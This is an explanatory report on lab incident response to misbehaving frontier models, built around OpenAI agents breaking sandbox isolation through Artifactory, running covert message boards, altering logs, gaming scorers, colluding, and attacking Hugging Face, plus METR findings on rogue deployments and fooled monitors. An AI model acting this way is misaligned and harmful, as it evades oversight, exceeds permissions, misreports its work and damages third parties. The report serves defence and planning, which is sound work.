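# How an AI lab should organize its response when a frontier model acts against its developers

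## What counts as a model acting against its developers, and why ordinary incident plans fall short

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They use these models internally to write code and run experiments, often well before release, and they test what the models can do. In 2026, during this internal use and testing, several models did things their developers had not allowed, including attacking other companies' computers. A lab that discovers this has to respond quickly. It can borrow much from the way organizations handle hacking attacks and large computer outages, but not everything, because the suspected model is the lab's own product and may still be running inside the lab.

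A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. An agent is a model running with tools that let it take actions such as executing code, and many agents can run on the same weights at once. Labs usually confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what they can reach. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

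A misbehaviour incident occurs when a model knowingly or persistently acts outside what its developers allowed and causes, or could cause, serious harm. The term doesn't cover honest mistakes, or harm a model does because a user asked for it, which is misuse.

### From cheating to escape

The mildest case is an agent that cheats on a test. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video commentary on safety research, describes two examples. One agent, told to make a program run faster, disabled the timer that measured it. Another came across the answer key and deliberately submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away. Such cheating harms only the measurement, so a lab can reasonably treat it as a research problem rather than an emergency. But agents can go much further to get a passing score. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning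 and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, most commonly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox is more serious, because it can reach systems whose owners never planned for it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes how an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a constrained environment and then took extra steps to publicize the exploit on public websites. Anthropic attributed nearly all the severe incidents to earlier internal versions and said the final model was greatly improved, but it did not claim that the reckless behaviour was gone.

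In the most severe incidents, an agent exfiltrates weights or disables monitoring. Exfiltration means moving weights, data or credentials out of the systems where they are meant to stay. The lab can't switch off a copy of the model running on someone else's machines, and without monitoring it may not know that it needs to switch a model off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents inside the company got partway to this level in July 2026, when they read credentials belonging to its security-monitoring tool. Some labs have protected weights more strongly. 80,000 Hours reported that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to weights, so an agent with one employee's permissions would still need a second approval. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta.

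### How often it happens

The broadest outside review of agents inside labs is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran this pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the company decide which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and then published one assessment covering all four.

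That assessment concerns what METR calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The likely motive is to get more computing power, which is limited and helps agents finish their tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

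METR also keeps a public collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. METR took 18 from its own capability tests and 24 from public documents, and companies in the pilot shared 2 anonymously. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how its models were tested. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others.

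The figure of 44 is not a rate. METR included only the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests, and it cannot rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Rates exist only for narrow settings, where they can be very high. After METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor. 80,000 Hours, which cites both figures, notes that cheating is this common only when tasks are very difficult or impossible.

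The collection is useful for planning a response because it shows how well the agents hid. METR scored each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both were present in 25 of the 44 cases, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case wherever a company applied it.

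METR itself lists the pilot's limitations. Companies could withdraw silently and redact non-public facts, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The July attack followed, and in August Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. By the end of September, METR's president had testified about patterns across the industry before a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

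### The ordinary security response

Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a standard American reference for responding to computer intrusions. Its 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. This model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually over in a day or two. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision, published in April 2025. Because recovery now often takes weeks or months, it divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Organizations apply lessons at any point instead of waiting until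 the end.

Typically, monitoring tools flag an odd event, and analysts check it against set criteria and declare an incident. Responders, ideally under a designated lead, rank it by factors such as the importance of the systems involved and what they know about the attacker. They contain it, for instance by isolating an infected machine, and then eradicate it by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the flaws that let the intruder in. They restore systems from checked backups and write a report. Throughout, they keep records and protect their integrity. Nelson and colleagues also want the written policy to specify which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment.

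Much of this also applies to a misbehaving model. NIST's definition of an incident includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, regardless of who or what commits them, so it covers an agent that leaves its sandbox. But the guide's procedures are written with human attackers in mind. All seven of its sample incidents feature "an attacker", who might send phishing emails or deploy ransomware. Among familiar threats, a misbehaving agent is most like a malicious insider, but the guide's advice for handling insiders includes notifying human resources, which doesn't apply to a model.

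### What changes when the suspect is a model

Ordinary incident plans fall short first because a model can act through many agents at once, while a human intruder has limited time and attention. Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, that used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat during a single week in July. One of NIST's examples of containment is halting an infected container, the packaged environment in which a program runs, but with a model this stops only one run. The same weights keep running elsewhere, other agents may already have what the halted one learned, and the lab may own other checkpoints and derivative models (models trained from the suspect's weights or outputs) with the same tendencies.

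Intrusion detection also depends heavily on spotting unauthorized access, but agents are often authorized. 80,000 Hours describes how many staff at technology companies let agents inherit their permissions and act without asking. The agents that built the first message board at OpenAI used credentials the company had issued to them and exploited no vulnerability. Disabling breached accounts does little in such a case, so responders have to withdraw valid access, which may stop legitimate work that depends on the same accounts.

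NIST treats logs as vital to detection, response and recovery, but an agent's transcript is partly its own writing, and some of the July agents tried to alter theirs. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that when a lab treats a model as a potential adversary, it should treat the model's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. Staff messages need similar suspicion, since the July agents got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. If responders discuss a shutdown over a channel like that, the suspected model may learn of it. A plan therefore needs an out-of-band channel, one that does not depend on the systems under suspicion.

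The model under investigation may also be one of the tools responders use to investigate. Security teams rely on software to reduce huge volumes of events to something a person can read, and AI labs increasingly use models for this. According to 80,000 Hours, labs mostly monitor their models with their own models because permission to use a competitor's is hard to get. A lab can test such a monitor by planting invented examples of misconduct and seeing whether it flags them, but 80,000 Hours reports that companies were not yet running these tests at scale in May 2026. It is better to start them before an incident than during one.

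Intent is the most awkward difference from ordinary incidents. NIST suggests that responders consider the character of the threat actor when they set priorities, but when the actor is a model, they may have no settled view of its character for weeks. Early versions of Mythos Preview, told to end one evaluation job, shut down several. Verma and Tkeshelashvili read this as a control failure that can be explained without a coherent hidden goal. The July agents tampered with logs, which looks like hiding from overseers, but Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their usual target was the automated scorer. Responders who wait for proof of malice will therefore start late. It is safer to grade an incident by what the agent did and what it could reach, and to leave motive to the investigation. The "or" in "knowingly or persistently" is there for the same reason,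 since responders can see persistence in the logs long before anyone can establish that the agent acted knowingly.

Some of the differences favour the lab. It holds the weights, so it can stop every copy that has not left its systems, and it can often read the suspected model's reasoning. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, and current models work through hard problems in similarly readable notes. As of October 2026, Rein still considered AI systems relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. A lab would be unwise to build its plan on the assumption that this advantage will last.

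### What has to be settled beforehand

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that labs' published safety policies concentrate on prevention, through capability tests, deployment gates and limits on use, and neglect the capacity to respond when prevention fails. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of the lab but does not go on to improve itself, an ambiguous situation for which the policies have no explicit trigger. Mengesha proposes precommitment, in which each party files "if-then" plans before a crisis.

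Mengesha is writing about coordination among labs, governments and cloud providers, but the case for it is at least as strong inside one company, where security staff, alignment researchers and the owners of a training run may never have discussed who can overrule whom. OpenAI reached a similar view after July. It found that agents' behaviour did not always fit its safety or security categories, and it promised to clarify who decides on pausing, isolation, notification and restoration.

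Triggers written in advance can be wrong. Mengesha acknowledges that false alarms erode credibility and build pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm accumulate. Nelson and colleagues accept that no organization can have a detailed procedure for every situation. But a lab can still settle in advance who decides and on what evidence.

The plan has to name an incident commander, who directs the response and answers for its decisions until formally relieved. The commander needs authority across departments that do not normally take orders from each other. The plan also has to say who may pause a model, and whether activity stops by default when nobody can clear an alert in time. For containment, responders need a current inventory of running agents, checkpoints and derivative models, along with the credentials they hold. They also need a copy of the evidence that the suspected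 model cannot write to, and a way to analyze it that does not rely on that model alone. The plan must provide an out-of-band communication channel and identify the outside parties the lab will have to notify, such as breached companies and regulators. The lab should decide in advance who will review the incident, how much outside investigators will see, and who must approve a restart.

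## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face before it began. Nearly everything public about how they handled them comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, because METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. The technical report gives exact UTC times for much of what agents and responders did, but it rarely gives the reasons for people's decisions. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains no reasoning from any OpenAI employee.

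The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many agents shared one set of Artifactory credentials.

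### Two warnings before July

Agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory on 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found these notes and added their own, turning the files into a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI did not name the team or describe what it did next, and the board stayed up for almost six more weeks.

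On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts within half an hour. The next day, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about something else, systematic probing of the internal network. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and linked it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, so it continued.

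OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so the probing may have looked like the test working normally, and the activity the responders had seen was all internal. But the agents were supposed to work alone and stay in their sandboxes, and the responders had found them doing neither. The responders apparently missed the new administrator accounts, since the first discovery of one that OpenAI mentions was on 5 July. A closer look at Artifactory, which they already knew the agents were misusing, would probably have revealed the accounts. Evidence that agents controlled a service many research workloads depend on would have been much harder to dismiss than an alert about probing.

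Stopping the run would not have been enough by itself. The accounts would have remained, agents in other runs could still have used the board, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched in July. The main benefit would have been time to investigate while the agents were idle. Instead, agents had free access to Artifactory for another eight days, and from 29 June they were executing their own code on it.

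### The rebuild and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. While restoring the service the next day, responders noticed unusual activity, and at 19:50 they opened a security incident. They found an unauthorized account, unauthorized storage areas and altered settings, which together suggested an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI also removed the shared credentials from new research workloads, blocked the known vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to JFrog. By the standards of ordinary security work, the response was quick and orderly.

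The rebuild also wiped the message board. Early press accounts, published after a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, made this sound deliberate. The Star's *OpenAI models joined forces months ahead of Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that safety staff had shut the board down, and Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had deleted it. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said the board was cleared as a side effect of the rebuild. According to that post, the leaders of the July response did not realize that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had also written on X in August that the company was not aware of the covert communication at that point.

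The leaders made a very different mistake in each version. In the first, they restarted the test knowing that agents had been organizing against their restrictions. In the second, they believed they had repaired a compromised server. The second version is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and comes directly from OpenAI, although it also makes the leaders look better.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Some evidence supported this belief, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed around midday on 6 July. However, OpenAI does not say whether anyone was watching for such attempts.

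The repairs closed particular routes but left the agents' situation almost unchanged. The agents still faced tasks they could not solve, ran with reduced safeguards, and had access to a shared Artifactory. An agent running on OpenAI's internal research model had created one of the unauthorized accounts in June, and OpenAI ran the same model on the same test again. That model had also been in training during the weeks when the board and the internet access existed. OpenAI restarted on a large scale. Greenblatt reports that the ExploitGym experiments it started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents.

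Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about a day after the restart at most. They used a different flaw in Artifactory, one that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. By 16:01 they had a new message board, which worked by a different method from the first. (A graphic in OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuild under 8 July, but the log in the technical report puts it on 6 July, which fits the restart on the 7th.)

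The responders could have planned for another unknown flaw in this service, although they can't fairly be blamed for failing to patch it before anyone had found it. Agents had just discovered one such flaw, so it was reasonable to expect that they might discover another. OpenAI could have kept Artifactory disconnected from the test, or run a few dozen agents for a day and read their transcripts. The measures it lists for 5 and 6 July do not include monitoring the agents' actions more closely. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, or whether anyone who studies model behaviour took part in the decision.

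### The attack on Hugging Face

The new board grew much faster than the old one. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Greenblatt found that by the end of 13 July, the board's roughly 1,200 agents, including the 700 or so that joined the attack, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of over 13,000 a day. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

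On 9 July agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents began compromising Hugging Face itself early on 11 July, when one of its servers returned confidential settings to an agent. At 16:07 an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face machine for the first time. In under 13 hours, agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

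Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages about 160 an hour, day and night, counting only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

OpenAI's account records no alert during this period. The agents discussed the attack openly in their written reasoning, and some noted that it was outside the scope of their task, but OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than on research workloads like this one. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but it is an easy test, because OpenAI revised its monitoring after the attack, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

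### One attack, two investigations

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The disclosure attributed the attack to an agentic "security-research harness" running on an unknown model, as quoted in Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

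OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (The timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on the Black Hat talk, gives the date as 16 July.) Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its own servers. The description of the attacker should have prompted OpenAI to at least search its outgoing traffic for contact with Hugging Face. This would have taken little effort, and any lab that runs hacking tests could make such a search routine whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified agents.

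Hugging Face had some of the evidence. Its investigation found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it had done so by 17 July. If it had, OpenAI might have connected the two cases three days sooner by asking Hugging Face a broader question.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the test came at 12:03 on 19 July. It concerned unusual requests made with Artifactory's access rights inside OpenAI's network and had no apparent link to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Before then, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, took control of the machine Artifactory ran on at 15:59, and created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders needed some of that time to connect the alert to ExploitGym. But the most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems that day came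 after the alert, which is a strong argument for pausing first and investigating afterwards. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't clear an alert within 30 minutes.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stashed in an account on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to get the credentials revoked, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in and had come across the same outside account. OpenAI therefore connected its agents to the break-in largely because it had contacted Hugging Face to warn it. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July, before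 it had finished shutting down the models involved (OpenAI, 2026).

### Where the time went

The intervals below come from the dates and times in OpenAI's technical report. The date of the first sighting is approximate.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board (about 26 May) | Alert about network probing (27 June) | About 32 days |
| Alert about network probing (27 June) | Security incident over Artifactory (5 July) | 8 days |
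| Alert about network probing (27 June) | First command on a Hugging Face server (11 July) | 14 days |
| Alert about network probing (27 June) | Alert that led to the shutdown (19 July) | 22 days |
| Rebuilt Artifactory online (6 July, 01:16) | Agents back on the internet (8 July, 00:06) | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| First command on a Hugging Face server (11 July, 16:07) | Alert that led to the shutdown (19 July, 12:03) | 7 days 20 hours |
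| Alert that led to the shutdown (19 July, 12:03) | Responders begin stopping the test (17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | OpenAI's disclosure (21 July) | 5 days |

A faster response on 19 July would have protected OpenAI's secrets but would not have helped Hugging Face, because the last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 13 July, almost six days before the alert. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to act on what its staff already knew in May, June or early July, or notice the agents' return to the internet on 8 July.

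### Why the leaders of the July response did not know

When the leaders of the July response took charge, two groups inside OpenAI had already come across the message board: a team that saw it in late May, and the responders to the 27 June alert, only eight days earlier. A divide between researchers and security staff may explain why the July leaders didn't learn of it from the May team. But the June responders were themselves handling a security alert, so information also failed to pass from one incident response to the next.

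OpenAI has not explained either failure, but it is writing rules that say which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. This suggests that in May an employee who noticed agents passing notes had no clear duty to tell anyone in particular. Agents often do strange things in training, and researchers treat most of them as routine. Without a rule, staff would have escalated the notes only if somebody found them alarming.

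The June decision probably made matters worse. Once the on-call staff had advised that the test could continue, the alert no longer looked like something leaders needed to know about, and the message board became a detail in a resolved case. To find it on 5 July, someone would have had to search earlier alerts for Artifactory or ExploitGym, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone did.

The July incident also had a satisfying explanation that didn't involve the board. Artifactory had crashed, and responders found an intruder's account and traced it to a flaw they could block. They could explain the damage to the server without asking what the agents had been saying to each other. Stuckey wrote that the investigators' theory that day was very different from what OpenAI later learned. The rebuild then removed the board from the live system. The preserved storage presumably still contained the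 messages, but people racing to restore a service have little reason to read old files.

The technical report made the missed warnings public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the May sighting and the June decision, and quoted the company's concession that, in hindsight, some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". When reporters asked why the staff who knew about the board had not told the leaders, a spokesperson repeated the point about hindsight and said OpenAI was still working on coordination. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concluded that the technical report raised more questions than it answered.

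In May, a team saw that agents in isolated sandboxes were talking to each other and reaching the internet against the rules. The team could have reported it on those grounds alone. Some of what went wrong is clear only in hindsight, since nobody reading a request for a missing file that month could have predicted an attack on another company two months later.

### What responders could have known at the time

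By the evening of 5 July, people at OpenAI had separately discovered that agents were exchanging messages, that some had reached the internet without permission, that some had moved through the internal network, and that an intruder had taken over Artifactory. According to the published account, nobody had put these findings together. Anyone who had would have seen that agents had repeatedly broken their isolation over six weeks, in several ways. That was enough to justify keeping the test closed on 7 July, even without knowing about the second flaw or what the agents would do next.

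OpenAI's records contained other important facts, but nobody had looked for them. On 13 May, an agent in training used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file. On 26 May, agents used other exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity is connected to the July attack. But an investigator who followed up the May sighting might have found the credential use and learned that agents would use strangers' credentials on another company's systems. The investigator would then have interpreted both the June alert and Hugging Face's 16 July announcement differently.

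Some facts that now seem central were not available to OpenAI in early July. It learned only from later reviews of training transcripts that it had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that this behaviour had increased during one of the runs that produced the internal model. Only the later investigations showed that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. A responder on 7 July could have suspected that impossible tasks were driving the agents to cheat, but could not have known how closely the two were linked. Most of the 1,200 agents on the second board had not started running by then.

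In September, after OpenAI had published its report, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an outside wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI called this another case of misalignment, similar to those it had already disclosed, but did not say what it knew about the wiki or when it found out.

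## Setting up the command structure

When OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the network alert of 27 June, they advised that the ExploitGym run did not need to stop. OpenAI's account leaves open whether they had the authority to make that decision and, if not, who did. California's fire services had a similar problem half a century ago, when several agencies would fight the same fire with nobody clearly in charge of them all. In response, they developed the Incident Command System (ICS), now the standard US method for organizing an emergency response. Google later simplified ICS for handling computer outages. An AI lab can start from Google's version but needs to restore some of what Google removed.

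### How ICS works

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed about 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. Federal, state and local fire agencies then set up a joint programme, FIRESCOPE, to work out what had gone wrong. Crews had used conflicting radio codes, and it was often unclear who answered to whom. Some units had gone to the fires without coordinating with anyone, which firefighters call freelancing. FIRESCOPE developed the Incident Command System (ICS) during the 1970s to fix these problems. A 2003 presidential directive made ICS part of a national system that state and local agencies must adopt to receive federal preparedness funding.

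Under ICS, one incident commander runs the response, and everyone else reports to exactly one supervisor. The commander sets the objectives and leaves the tactics to four sections:

- Operations does the hands-on work, such as fighting the fire.
- Planning gathers information, tracks people and equipment, and keeps the records.
- Logistics supplies food, transport and communications equipment.
- Finance and administration tracks costs, working hours and claims.

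Some incidents also need a fifth section for intelligence and investigations. Three officers report directly to the commander. The safety officer watches for danger to the responders and can immediately stop an unsafe action. The liaison officer deals with other organizations, and the public information officer with the press and the public.

A commander fills only the positions the incident requires and personally covers the rest, so one person can run a small response alone. As the response grows, its structure depends on span of control, the number of people each supervisor manages. That number should be between three and seven, ideally about five. A supervisor with more than seven people has to divide the group and appoint leaders.

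Responders work in fixed periods, often of 12 or 24 hours. For each period, the commander approves an incident action plan that sets out the objectives, who is responsible for each one, how responders will communicate and what to do if someone is injured. The first plan can be verbal and incomplete, because issuing it quickly matters more than making it thorough.

Command changes hands formally. The outgoing commander briefs the successor, and everyone is told when the change takes effect. A more senior person does not take command simply by arriving.

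When several organizations respond and none can give orders to the others, they can form a unified command. A fire chief and a police chief, for example, agree on one set of objectives and one plan, while each keeps authority over their own people.

Researchers have found little evidence that ICS improves outcomes. But it does settle who is in charge, and OpenAI's account of June does not.

### What Google kept

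Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping large computer services running and responding when they fail. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes a version of ICS with four roles. The incident commander keeps track of the overall situation, assigns the other roles and covers any left unfilled. The operations lead directs the repair, and only the operations team may change the affected system. The communications lead sends out regular updates. The planning lead handles longer-term matters, such as filing bug reports, arranging handovers, ordering dinner and tracking temporary changes so that engineers can undo them later.

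The commander stays out of the technical work because it would take up too much of their attention. Google's book illustrates this with an invented outage. The on-call engineer is so busy looking for the fault that she can't think about the wider problem or keep her colleagues informed. Another engineer then makes a change without telling her, and the outage gets worse.

A misbehaviour incident is even more distracting because there is so much to read. Reading the July agents' 70,000 messages and files, at a minute each, would take one person over 1,100 hours. A commander who starts reading will soon know a lot about a few agents but may lose track of whether the others have stopped.

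Google could fold logistics into planning because responders' laptops and accounts usually still work during an outage, and it could do without a safety officer because an outage doesn't normally threaten the people repairing it. A lab can't count on either condition when the suspect is a model with access to its internal systems. Its responders may need clean computers, new accounts and an out-of-band channel, and supplying these, possibly in the middle of the night, is enough work to justify a separate logistics section. They also need a safety officer to check whether their own actions are dangerous. For instance, if a responder logs in to a compromised machine with an administrator's password, the agents may capture the password. The investigations section, which is optional in ICS, becomes essential because responders can't finish containment until they know which agents, credentials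 and machines are involved.

### The roles in a lab

Hospitals have already adapted ICS to unusual and dangerous infections. The *Special Pathogen Incident Response Guide* (2024) from NETEC, a US training centre for treating these infections, keeps the standard ICS titles and adds duties specific to such cases. The liaison officer coordinates with a regional treatment centre that specializes in these diseases, and the hospital asks outside agencies for help identifying the pathogen. A lab may need similar help to understand its own model. After the July attack, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and worked with METR and the research organization Redwood Research to assess how the agents behaved. A lab can get such help faster if the contracts are already signed.

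Labs have less to draw on from their own field. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. The paper's framework sorts incidents into three severity classes and covers both the immediate response and longer-term measures to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The table sets out one possible organization for a lab, combining roles from ICS and SRE.

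| Role | Who fills it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | A trained person on an on-call rota, from outside the affected project | Sets objectives, assigns roles, makes decisions and records the reasons |
| Operations lead | Infrastructure, supported by security engineers | Stops runs, withdraws credentials, cuts network access |
| Investigation lead | Alignment, supported by security analysts | Works out what the agents did, what they could reach and what they might do next |
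| Evidence lead | Forensic specialists from the security team | Copies and protects logs, transcripts and checkpoints |
| Planning lead | A reliability engineer or programme manager | Keeps the incident log, drafts the next objectives, arranges shifts and clean equipment |
| Communications lead | Communications or policy staff | Updates employees and executives, contacts outside parties |
| Safety officer | A senior security engineer or alignment researcher with no other task | Checks the responders' own actions and stops dangerous ones |
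| Legal adviser | Legal department | Advises on duties to notify others and keep records |
| Executive sponsor | A senior executive from outside the affected project | Gives the commander written authority, briefs the board |

The five leads, the safety officer and the legal adviser all report to the commander, which makes seven direct reports, the most that ICS allows. In a small incident the commander can also do the safety officer's job, but it is one of the first jobs to delegate as the response grows.

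Security staff appear in several places because they do different jobs, and an engineer who is blocking network routes can't also trace what agents did last week. Alignment researchers belong in the investigation from the first hour, even when the incident looks like an ordinary break-in. On 5 July, an alignment researcher whose only job was to explain the agents' behaviour would have had a reason to open OpenAI's stored copy of Artifactory and read the messages.

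The evidence lead should not report to the operations lead, who is under pressure to get systems running again and may want to wipe a machine before anyone has copied it. If the two disagree, the commander decides.

Within the first hour, the planning lead should search earlier alerts and incident records for the same systems, models and tests. On 5 July, this search would probably have found the June alert. It is a small clerical task that can easily be missed if nobody is assigned to it.

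Once an outside organization is involved, the communications lead needs a separate liaison officer. A liaison officer who knew about the Artifactory takeover would have been better placed to ask Hugging Face on 17 July whether the attacker could have come from OpenAI.

The legal adviser should have direct access to the commander but no veto over containment. Lawyers may have good reasons to delay a public statement for an hour, but those reasons rarely apply to stopping a running agent.

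The board should not be in the chain of command. Directors can't follow events minute by minute, and one who calls a responder might give an instruction that contradicts the commander's. The executive sponsor therefore briefs the board at agreed times and passes any decisions it makes to the commander. OpenAI already has suitable bodies for this. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, makes recommendations to management, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight.

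The four parts of the ICS action plan need little change. Here is an illustrative plan for the first four hours:

- Objective: stop every run of the suspected checkpoint by 18:00, and confirm from network traffic as well as the job scheduler that none is still active.
- Responsibility: the operations lead stops the runs, and the investigation lead checks independently that they have stopped.
- Communication: everyone uses the out-of-band channel, with an update every 30 minutes.
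- Injury: if agents may have obtained a responder's credentials, the responder stops work and calls the safety officer, who has the credentials revoked.

Security and alignment each have expertise the other lacks, but a single commander should lead both. Unified command, in which joint commanders share authority, exists for organizations that can't give each other orders. A lab's departments all answer to one chief executive, who can appoint a commander, and joint commanders would again leave staff unsure who decides. Unified command makes more sense between a lab and the cloud company that owns the computers its models run on, because each controls systems that the other can't. It would be harder to arrange with a victim such as Hugging Face, which may sue the lab and has good reason to run its own investigation. A liaison officer on each side is more realistic there.

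### Who should command

The commander should come from a small group of people who have trained for the job and take turns being on call. Reliability engineers and security responders are the obvious candidates, since they already handle emergencies at night. Practice matters more than seniority, so a vice-president who has never run an incident will probably do worse than an engineer who has run 20, as long as the engineer has written authority to give orders across departments.

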